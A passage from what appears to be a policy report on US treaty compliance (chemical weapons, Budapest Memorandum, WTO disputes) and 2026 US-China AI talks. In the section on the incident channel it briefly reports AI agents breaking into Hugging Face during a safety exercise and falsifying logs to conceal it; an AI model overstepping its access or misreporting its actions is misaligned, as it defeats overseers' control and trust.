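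The United States was more cautious about challenge inspections, which it could not plan for. In 1984 it proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime", expecting the Soviet Union to say no. After the Soviets accepted the idea in 1987, American officials worried about their own military and commercial secrets, and by 1991 they were asking for weaker rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request within 12 hours, and the host can protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms the inspectors enter.

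The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that he decides may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Refusing a challenge inspection would violate the convention, whatever domestic law allows. The refusal provision also gives other governments an excuse to claim the same exception.

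No member had ever requested a challenge inspection by the time the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons stockpile, so the law had not been tested against one. Governments that suspected cheating, including the American one, preferred to ask questions privately. An accuser risks revealing its intelligence sources, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return.

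The OPCW's dependence on the United States became obvious in 2002. José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who led it, had been re-elected unanimously two years earlier. The United States, which paid 22% of the organisation's budget, accused him of mismanagement and threatened to withhold its contribution unless he left. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention. If he had succeeded, OPCW inspectors would have gone there while the Bush administration was preparing its case for war. In April 2002 the members voted to dismiss him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In 2003, after his successor had taken over, an international labour tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation.

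The vote shows that a dominant power can remove the head of an inspection body without a veto if enough other members care more about keeping that power's funding than about protecting the official. It does not prove that Bustani was right about the American motive.

### The Budapest Memorandum

The United States had reciprocal obligations under each of these treaties, whereas the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 was mostly a promise by strong states to a weaker one. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, although Russia controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, it received financial help and fuel for its nuclear power stations, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and existing borders.

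The three states also promised not to attack Ukraine or use economic pressure to make it serve their interests. They agreed to ask the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it suffered aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if anyone questioned whether they were keeping their commitments. The memorandum was much weaker than a mutual guarantee such as Locarno, because it required no signatory to defend Ukraine and set no penalty for a breach. American negotiators insisted that the English text use the word "assurances" because they thought "guarantees" would imply a promise to fight.

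Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, and Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov refused to meet his Ukrainian counterpart when the American and British ministers arranged talks in Paris. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have condemned it. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

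Better verification would have made no difference, because the invasion was already plain to see. Ukraine had carried out its side by June 1996, so it had nothing left to withhold if the other states broke their promises, which had no end date. Moscow and Washington had both refused to take this risk of acting first when they disagreed over the order of steps in the Baruch Plan.

The United States interpreted its own obligations under the Budapest Memorandum narrowly. Belarus, which had received the same assurances as Ukraine, complained that American sanctions broke the promise not to use economic pressure. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding, and that the sanctions did not break it anyway because they were about human rights.

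### Why did the United States comply?

At least three things could explain why the United States complied with these treaties. It may have feared that a rival would respond with the same weapons, it may not have wanted the weapons much, or its own laws may have constrained it. The conditions under which compliance would end depend on which explanation is right.

If fear of a matching response kept the United States in a treaty, it should have left once its rival could no longer respond. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty fits this prediction, but Bush also wanted missile defences more than Nixon had, which could also explain it. New START gives clearer evidence about fear. The United States seems to have stayed within the treaty's limits, even though they are no longer legally binding and American officials now say they may need more warheads. One plausible reason is that Russia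 could add hundreds of warheads of its own. Another is a shortage of money and workers, since the existing programme to replace old missiles is years late.

Fear of a matching response explains much less about why the United States destroyed its chemical weapons. Syria used sarin in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. If American compliance had depended on others complying, the army might have stopped destroying its stockpile, but Congress kept paying for the work. The best explanation is that the weapons had little value. The 1985 law and local campaigns against leaking stockpiles gave politicians further reasons to finish.

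Domestic law constrained the United States most in the dispute over Reagan's missile defence tests, when Congress defended the ABM Treaty against the president. It did not keep the United States in that treaty in 2002 or in the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and it made inspections of American chemical sites weaker than the chemical weapons treaty required. Domestic law can therefore help bind the United States as long as Congress supports the treaty and the president does not withdraw from it.

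### Does good compliance mean a strong treaty?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that good compliance records can mislead, because states may keep their treaties only because they sign ones that require little of them. They were answering scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had concluded from states' usual compliance that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state gains more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so the others need a stronger punishment to deter it.

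The repeated game used earlier for AI shows how this works. Suppose two states each cut their weapons by an amount x. Each gains 10x from the other's cut and loses x² from its own. Complying is then worth c = 10x − x² in each period, cheating is worth g = 10x once, and the collapse of the treaty leaves both with d = 0. The condition for complying becomes

w ≥ (g − c)/(g − d) = x²/10x = x/10.

Both states would do best with a cut of 5, which is worth 25 to each of them in every period. But a state would keep that treaty only if w, the weight it puts on the next period, were at least 0.5. If w is 0.3 for both states, they can sustain a cut of at most 3, worth 21 to each per period. They would sign that treaty and comply fully, so an observer who looked only at compliance would not see that each state was getting 4 less per period than it could. To sustain the cut of 5, they would need a penalty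 for cheating worth about 14.3.

The American record largely supports the objection that the United States accepts arms limits mainly when they forbid things it doesn't want or can't yet do. It gave up chemical weapons, which it could make but hardly wanted. In the 1980s it held back tests of space-based defences that it wanted but could not yet make work. New START allowed it more warheads than it thought it needed in 2013, and expired just as officials began to say they might need more. When the United States wanted a limited missile defence and could build one, it left the ABM Treaty. A cap on AI training would require real restraint from the United States as soon as an American company was able and willing to exceed it.

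Abram and Antonia Chayes explain some of the failures better than Downs, Rocke and Barsoom do. They argue that states often break treaties because the rules are unclear or because they lack the capacity to comply, and that in such cases help and discussion can achieve more than penalties. The missed deadline for destroying chemical weapons fits this explanation. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, since the Soviet Union gave it up only after years of American pressure.

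Other researchers have tried to separate the effect of a treaty from the choice to join it. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of this difference came from the kinds of countries that accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and had not accepted it, and still found an effect. This suggests that a commitment can change behaviour even when states choose whether to make it, but a rule about payments is very different from a limit on weapons.

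It is also hard to say what a state would have done without a treaty, because that depends on what it expected its rivals to do. In 1972 American officials doubted that missile defences would work, but they might have built them anyway if the Soviet Union had kept expanding its own. The treaty made that less likely. By the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, the treaty would look shallow compared with a world in which neither side was building defences, but much deeper compared with an arms race.

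## The World Trade Organization and the United States

From 1995 to 2019, any member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could bring a case against the United States before judges whose rulings the United States could not veto. The WTO could not punish members itself, but if the United States ignored a ruling, the injured state could lawfully retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on American goods. The United States changed its policy after most of the cases it lost, but it later disabled the appeals court at the centre of the system.

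### Why Washington asked for rulings it could not veto

The WTO grew out of a looser arrangement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. Under the older rules, a ruling needed every member's agreement, so the loser could block it. The United States complained about this for years. It also began to use Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 to impose sanctions, on its own authority, against countries it thought were breaking trade rules.

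Europe and Japan wanted the United States to stop punishing other countries on its own judgment. They had little enthusiasm for a stronger court but accepted one to achieve this. The law professors Brewster and Chilton explain in *Supplying Compliance* that the new system gave the United States automatic rulings and authorised retaliation, and in return no member could retaliate until the WTO had ruled.

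The United States led the campaign for binding dispute settlement because Congress wanted a better way to enforce American trade rights abroad, and Congress accepted that the same judges would rule on American laws. This was an odd choice for the strongest state, since negotiation favours powerful states, whereas rules help weak states hold powerful ones to their promises, as Brewster points out in *Rule-Based Dispute Resolution in International Trade Law*. Some members of Congress worried about sovereignty. A failed bill from Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, would have had a panel of federal judges review every case the United States lost, and would have let Congress vote on leaving if the panel thought the WTO had gone too far.

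The United States therefore gave up its veto over rulings and its freedom to punish other members without a ruling. In return, it got a court it could use against all of them. It has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

### From complaint to retaliation

Grimmett (2012), in *WTO Dispute Settlement*, a report for Congress, sets out the procedure. While the appeals court was working, it ran as follows:

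1. A government that thinks another has broken the rules asks for consultations. If these fail, it can request a panel, usually of three trade experts.
2. The accused state can object to the first request. At the next meeting, the members must set up the panel unless every one of them opposes it, including the state that asked for it. This "reverse consensus" also applies to adopting a ruling and authorising retaliation, so no single state can stop either.
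3. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms. Three of them heard each case.
4. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply. If the parties disagree about whether it has, a second panel decides.
5. If the loser has still not complied, the winner can negotiate compensation or ask to retaliate. Arbitrators set the amount, which may not exceed the trade the winner is losing. The winner should retaliate in the same sector if it can, but may turn to another, or even suspend protection for the loser's patents and copyrights.

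The retaliation covers only harm done after the deadline, which makes it better at ending a breach than at deterring one. Suppose a tariff is worth 10 a year to a government, and retaliation would cost it 15 a year. The government will drop the tariff just before retaliation starts. But if the case has taken 20 months, the government has already gained nearly 17 and doesn't have to pay it back. If retaliation would cost only 8 a year, the government can keep the tariff indefinitely and still gain 2 a year.

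Such a delay is tolerable for most goods because the injured exporters can recover once the tariff ends. The trade penalties some people have proposed for AI treaties would have to start much sooner, because a breach could give the violator a lasting advantage.

### Steel tariffs and cotton subsidies

In March 2002 George W. Bush imposed tariffs of 8 to 30 percent on ten categories of steel for up to three years. WTO rules allow temporary tariffs like these if a surge in imports injures an industry. The European Union complained within days, and seven other members also brought cases. In July 2003 a WTO panel ruled that the United States had not shown that rising imports had harmed its steelmakers. It also faulted the exemption of Canada and Mexico from the tariffs. The Appellate Body upheld most of the ruling in November.

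The European Union had already chosen which American goods to target in retaliation. The Los Angeles Times' *Steel Tariffs Are Judged Illegal* valued them at $2.2 billion, about 1.5% of the $150 billion in goods that America sold to Europe each year. Under the rules on this type of tariff, the Europeans could retaliate as soon as WTO members adopted the ruling, without waiting for arbitrators. They adopted it on 10 December 2003. Bush had lifted the tariffs six days earlier, according to the European Commission's record of the case.

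USTR's *Steel Tariffs The Big Picture For Small Business* quotes Bush's explanation that the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" and that economic circumstances had changed. American manufacturers that bought steel had also campaigned against them. But the timing suggests that the European threat determined when he lifted them. Even so, steelmakers had by then received more than half of the protection he had promised them.

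The cotton dispute took far longer. In September 2002 Brazil complained that American subsidies were pushing down the world price of cotton. It also objected to export credit guarantees, under which the US government promised to repay lenders if foreign buyers of American crops defaulted. Brazil won before a WTO panel in 2004 and on appeal in 2005. Congress repealed one cotton programme in 2006, but a second panel found that the United States had not fully complied.

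Brazil asked to impose nearly $3 billion in retaliation. The arbitrators allowed a smaller amount, which came to more than $800 million in 2010, and some of it could fall on American patents and copyrights. Before Brazil retaliated, the two governments made a deal. Brazil would hold off while they negotiated, and the United States would pay $147.3 million a year, less than a fifth of the 2010 amount, into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Brazil’s WTO Case Against the U.S. Cotton Program*.

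The payments stopped in October 2013 because of American budget cuts. The 2014 farm law then moved cotton growers to a subsidised insurance scheme and shortened the export guarantees. Brazil was still dissatisfied and seemed ready to return to the WTO. In October 2014 it accepted a final $300 million and gave up its right to retaliate, as USTR's *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014) announced. It also agreed not to bring new cases against American cotton support for a limited time.

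| | Steel | Cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | March 2002 | September 2002 |
| First ruling against the United States | July 2003 | September 2004 |
| Retaliation threatened or allowed | Tariffs on $2.2 billion of goods | More than $800 million |
| Who had to change the policy | The president | Mainly Congress |
| Time from complaint to end | 21 months | 12 years |
| Result | Tariffs lifted | Subsidies changed in part, and Brazil paid |

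Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current events, said the cotton payments bought the United States the privilege of continuing to subsidise its farmers in breach of the rules. It blamed the WTO's design, which leaves enforcement to the injured state. Brazil could drop the case once it was satisfied, although the subsidies also hurt cotton growers in West Africa, who got nothing from the deal. This criticism slightly understates what changed, since the United States ended one programme and rewrote others. Scholars disagree about whether the rules allow a state to pay instead of complying. Brewster and Chilton say that a losing state may keep its policy and accept retaliation, while the trade lawyer John Jackson argued that a ruling creates a duty to comply.

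A private settlement would do more damage to an AI treaty than to a trade agreement. If the United States paid China to overlook a forbidden training run, every other country would still face the risk from the model.

### How often the United States complied

Brewster and Chilton counted 113 complaints against the United States up to the end of 2011. They removed duplicates, settlements, unfinished cases and those the United States had won on the main issue, which left 37 defeats. By January 2012 the United States had fully complied in 24 of them, or 65%. Full compliance took an average of 1,022 days from the first complaint.

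That rate is probably too low. Brewster and Chilton took their list of unresolved cases from Grimmett's report, which shows that in four of the 13 the deadline for compliance fell after January 2012. Without these four, the United States had complied in 24 of 33 cases, or 73%. Three of the remaining nine unresolved cases concerned "zeroing", a way of calculating import duties that made foreign goods look more unfairly priced than they were. The United States reached an agreement on zeroing with Europe and Japan in February 2012, and counting those three cases as resolved would raise the rate to about 82%.

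These cases are better evidence that an agreement can bind the United States than its record on arms control, because the United States wanted the trade measures and defended them before the judges. But its sacrifices were small compared with giving up a military advantage.

Brewster and Chilton also tested what affected compliance. When a ruling required Congress to change a law, the United States was 42 to 63 percentage points less likely to comply. Presidents care more than legislators do about relations with other governments and can often act alone, whereas a bill can be blocked at many points in Congress. The value of American exports to the complaining country, a rough measure of how much that country could hurt the United States by retaliating, had no statistically significant effect.

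Retaliation may still have an effect, since an analysis of only 37 cases could easily miss a moderate one. Brewster and Chilton also suggest that outside pressure may have raised compliance in all cases equally. Size does seem to matter when the complaining country is very small. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. It claimed $3.4 billion a year in lost trade, and the arbitrators awarded it $21 million. Tariffs on that scale would have had hardly any effect on the United States, which responded to its loss by withdrawing its promise to open its gambling market. The two countries were still negotiating in 2012.

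### How the United States disabled the appeals court

Reverse consensus did not apply to appointing judges. Every WTO member had to agree before a seat on the Appellate Body could be filled, so each had a veto. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because it objected to his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal. All seven seats have been empty since late 2020.

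American officials say the judges invented obligations that governments had never agreed to. They also complain that the judges treated their own earlier decisions as precedents, missed the 90-day limit for appeals and kept hearing cases after their terms had ended. *The Crisis in Geneva*, Kucik's study of 25 years of disputes, confirms that the Appellate Body relied heavily on precedent. But it found little sign that the judges treated the United States worse than other members, since the United States lost 89% of the cases against it, compared with an average of 92% for all members. A South Korean newspaper article, 도's *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*, suggests that the real grievance was the number of rulings that limited American measures to protect domestic industries, and the long fight over zeroing supports this.

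A government that loses before a panel can now "appeal into the void". Because nobody can hear the appeal, the ruling never becomes final, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. The United States did this in October 2020, after a panel found that some of its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. Both Trump and Biden kept the tariffs. Other governments have done the same, and by September 2026 there had been 25 such appeals. By disabling the appeals court, the United States regained the power to block rulings against it, which it had given up in 1995, but every country it might sue gained that power too.

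In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Its members promise to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators and to accept the result. It has 61 of the WTO's 166 members and has resolved two appeals, according to *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO statement carried by EIN Presswire. The WTO's director-general argues that its main benefit is that members no longer stall disputes with one another by appealing to a body that cannot hear them. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot be used to challenge American tariffs.

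### Where the dispute stands in 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, which the WTO could no longer stop. Trump then used another legal basis to impose a general tariff of 15%, and ordered new investigations under Section 301, the law whose use Europe and Japan had tried to curb in the 1990s.

Brazil is now using what remains of the WTO's dispute system to challenge extra US duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, which followed two Section 301 investigations. It asked for a panel in November, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States cannot block a second request. But if it loses, it can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

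At the same meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the empty seats. The United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples of the judges exceeding their powers. Talks on reform have not brought the sides closer. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that a ministerial conference in Cameroon in March produced no meaningful result on reform, and in October Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* described another meeting that also produced none.

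The need for consensus has also kept the United States from getting a permanent ban on customs duties for software, films and other electronic transmissions. Members had renewed a temporary ban since 1998, but some developing countries worried about losing revenue, and it lapsed in March 2026.

### Does restraint help a leading state?

G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a state with an unusual amount of power, such as the winner of a major war, can gain by accepting rules that limit it. Weaker states then have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they cooperate more willingly and it needs less coercion. The rules should also keep protecting its interests after its lead shrinks, because governments and businesses adapt to them and find them hard to give up.

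The creation of the WTO fits this theory well. The United States gave up its veto over trade rulings just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no rival could have forced it to. Europe and Japan did not much want a court, but they accepted one because it would restrain the Americans.

The theory predicts less well how long the restraint would last. By 2017 China had become a serious economic rival, and Ikenberry's argument implies that this is when the United States should have valued the rules most, but it disabled the court instead. The United States argues that the judges had changed the original bargain, but accepting that defense would let a leading state escape its commitments whenever it decides that a court has misread them. Most other members still want the court back and many have agreed to a substitute, so their support for the rules depended less on American restraint than Ikenberry's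 theory suggests.

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) gives a less optimistic account of why powerful states join. He argues that international organisations have two sets of rules. The formal rules apply in ordinary times and give weaker states a real say. The informal rules let the leading state override the formal ones when it cares enough about the outcome. Other states accept this, as long as it doesn't happen too often, because they want the leading state to stay. Much of his evidence comes from the International Monetary Fund, where countries that mattered to the United States tended to get easier terms on their loans.

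The WTO's judges left less room for this kind of influence. The United States could delay, or pay as it paid Brazil, but it could not quietly stop a ruling. Blocking Chang's second term looks like an attempt to gain that ability by making other judges more careful. When the United States did override the system, it openly used a formal power. This fits Stone's underlying argument that a leading state will not tolerate an organisation it cannot override when the stakes are high, although the control he describes is informal. An AI treaty that let the United States quietly escape its obligations might therefore last longer, but it would restrain the country less.

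Mearsheimer thinks that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. The collapse of the appeals court supports him, since one strong state brought it about against the wishes of 132 others. The years before the collapse are harder for him to explain. If power decided the outcome, the United States should have complied more often with strong complainants than with weak ones, and Brewster and Chilton found no such pattern. A realist could answer that these cases were too minor to matter. That may be true of steel and cotton, but the argument can't be tested if every interest the United States gives up is counted as minor because it was given up.

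### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The 66 include the UN's main climate treaty, which the Senate approved in 1992, and the panel of scientists that advises governments on climate change, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

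The change may be smaller than the number makes it look. For UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or stops paying, and Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) notes that the administration was already disengaging from at least some of the organisations. An advisory panel cannot order the United States to do anything, so leaving one shows little about whether the country would keep a burdensome promise. The withdrawals are still evidence against Ikenberry's claim that institutions become hard to leave, because a president ended American participation with a memorandum even though some of the memberships were decades old.

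The United States remains in the WTO, although it could leave on six months' notice. As a member, it can still file complaints against others and veto the appointment of judges.

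## What governments have promised each other about AI so far

No international agreement limits how the United States develops AI. The country has signed one treaty on AI but not ratified it, and it opposes the United Nations' work on AI governance. Its promises to China concern human control of weapons and warnings about accidents. Unlike the WTO, none of these arrangements has judges or lets members retaliate when another breaks the rules.

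| Commitment | Parties | Main promise | Scope | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | States that ratify it; the United States has only signed | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Leaves out defence and most research; members may exempt national security | Reports and negotiation |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | One military use | No agreed response |
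| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Study AI and discuss it | Civilian AI, including the most capable models | No duties to breach |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Exchange views and set up a way to report incidents | Undefined | No agreed response |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | Humans take part in military decisions | Military use | No agreed response |

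Governments have also issued declarations at a series of AI summits. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a promise to cooperate on the risks of the most capable models. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. Neither declaration restricted anyone's research. The White House accord that Trump signed with six American technology companies in September 2026 binds no state, because it is voluntary and no other government is a party to it.

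### The Council of Europe convention and its exemptions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Biden administration signed it that day. Parties to the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect those rights, and consider banning uses they judge incompatible with human rights.

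The convention does not cover national defence. Members also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with other international law. The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train a model of almost any size without breaking the convention.

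Governments can apply the convention's rules to private companies directly or address the risks from those companies by other means. The United States, which joined the negotiations as an observer, had pressed for a treaty that covered only public bodies, and this choice was the compromise. Its pressure helped weaken the treaty, which it then did not ratify.

If a member breaks the rules, the others can question it about its regular reports and try to negotiate. Any member can leave on about three months' notice. The United States has signed the treaty but not joined it, so its obligation is even lighter. It should not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by announcing that it will not join, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

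### Why Washington opposes a panel with no powers

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts summarise research on civilian AI and cannot tell governments what to do. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. That September, Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI," according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement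 during summit with Trump* (2026).

Such strong language is surprising, because the panel only writes reports. The administration had left the similar panel on climate change a month before the vote, so it may dislike international scientific bodies in general. It may also fear that the panel would give other governments arguments for stricter rules later.

China wants the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated this on 28 September when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN is also a convenient forum for China, which formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, most of them in the developing world (Asia Times, 2026), because developing countries have most of the votes in the General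 Assembly. The United States is now losing votes at the UN, where the Soviet Union feared the majority in 1946.

Some advocates of regulation would prefer to start without China. Amodei proposed in June 2026 that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the effects of losing control of an AI system would spread beyond the coalition's borders, and that the coalition cannot check what happens outside them. He wants an international body to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. His proposal would cover more of the risk, but the United States would have to grant a power that it refuses even to discuss at the UN.

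### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the promise in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the first time the two countries had jointly ruled out a military use of AI.

The United States gave up nothing it wanted in the Lima statement, because its 2022 nuclear policy had already committed it to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under the statement, an AI system could still interpret the radar data and recommend a launch to a president with a few minutes to decide, and the president would formally be in control. Inspectors could hardly check compliance, since both countries keep their nuclear command systems extremely secret.

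The statement did not lead to a wider agreement on military AI. In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China declined to sign it.

### What the two governments agreed in September 2026

Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said it would produce a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session was held as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*.

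Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
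| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in the stricter sense. The White House said that Xi had agreed to adopt the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint. The disagreement is trivial, but it shows how two governments can leave the same talks with different ideas of what they agreed.

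The two texts are almost identical apart from the name, and equally vague. Ben Berkowitz of Axios pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would call for a message or what it would contain. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent mentioned two possible subjects for later talks: AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups.

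### When a government would use the channel

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American state broadcaster VOA that the channel would first require each country to make its own AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two governments would then need a threshold for when to notify each other, and probably technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission.

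Within the United States, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

Whether Washington would report such an accident depends on what it expects from silence. Suppose that, if it says nothing, there is a probability p that China traces the intrusion, takes it for an attack and retaliates, which would cost the United States R. Reporting costs s in embarrassment and exposed secrets. China believes the report with probability b, and retaliates if it does not. Reporting is the better choice when pR is greater than s + (1 − b)R, or

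p > s/R + (1 − b).

With s = 5 and R = 50, a government that is certain to be believed should report any accident with more than a 10% chance of provoking retaliation. If the chance of being believed falls to 90%, the threshold rises to 20%. If it falls to 50%, the threshold rises to 60%, and most accidents would go unreported.

The channel therefore suits accidents the other side would probably notice anyway. It gives a government little reason to disclose a near miss inside a laboratory, although such a near miss might reveal the most about the danger of losing control of AI.

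A channel also fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

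### The unwritten understanding at Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at their next meeting. He said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks and reports his warning that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

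Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Beijing objected. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

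Bessent announced a more specific result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." Later in the interview he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

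The first promise would forbid a drone to pick its own targets, while the second would allow it as long as a commander had ordered the operation. The first could constrain the United States, whose secretary of war had announced a new command for autonomous warfare seven weeks earlier. The second would probably change very little, since no government is known to plan a major attack without a human ordering it.

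VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, so nobody can settle which version the presidents meant. The White House had not answered a request for more detail when Frudd (2026) published *Bessent*. For now, the only evidence of a promise by China is an American official's statement.

The presidents did put their names to a text that day, the four-point declaration with Vladimir Putin. The version in Global Times' *Full text* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It also omits the 2024 promise about human control of nuclear weapons, although the fourth point concerns nuclear war and would have been the obvious place to renew that promise with Russia included.

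The declaration's third point may matter more for any future AI treaty. In it, the three governments called state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its powers. The United States had imposed sanctions on the court in October (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). All three governments would start out opposed to a treaty that let an international court try officials for approving a forbidden training run.

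### Would either side accept a limit?

Trump has rejected limits more often than he has accepted them. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and estimated its lead over China at one to two years, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months. He also said he would rather not share technology, since "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

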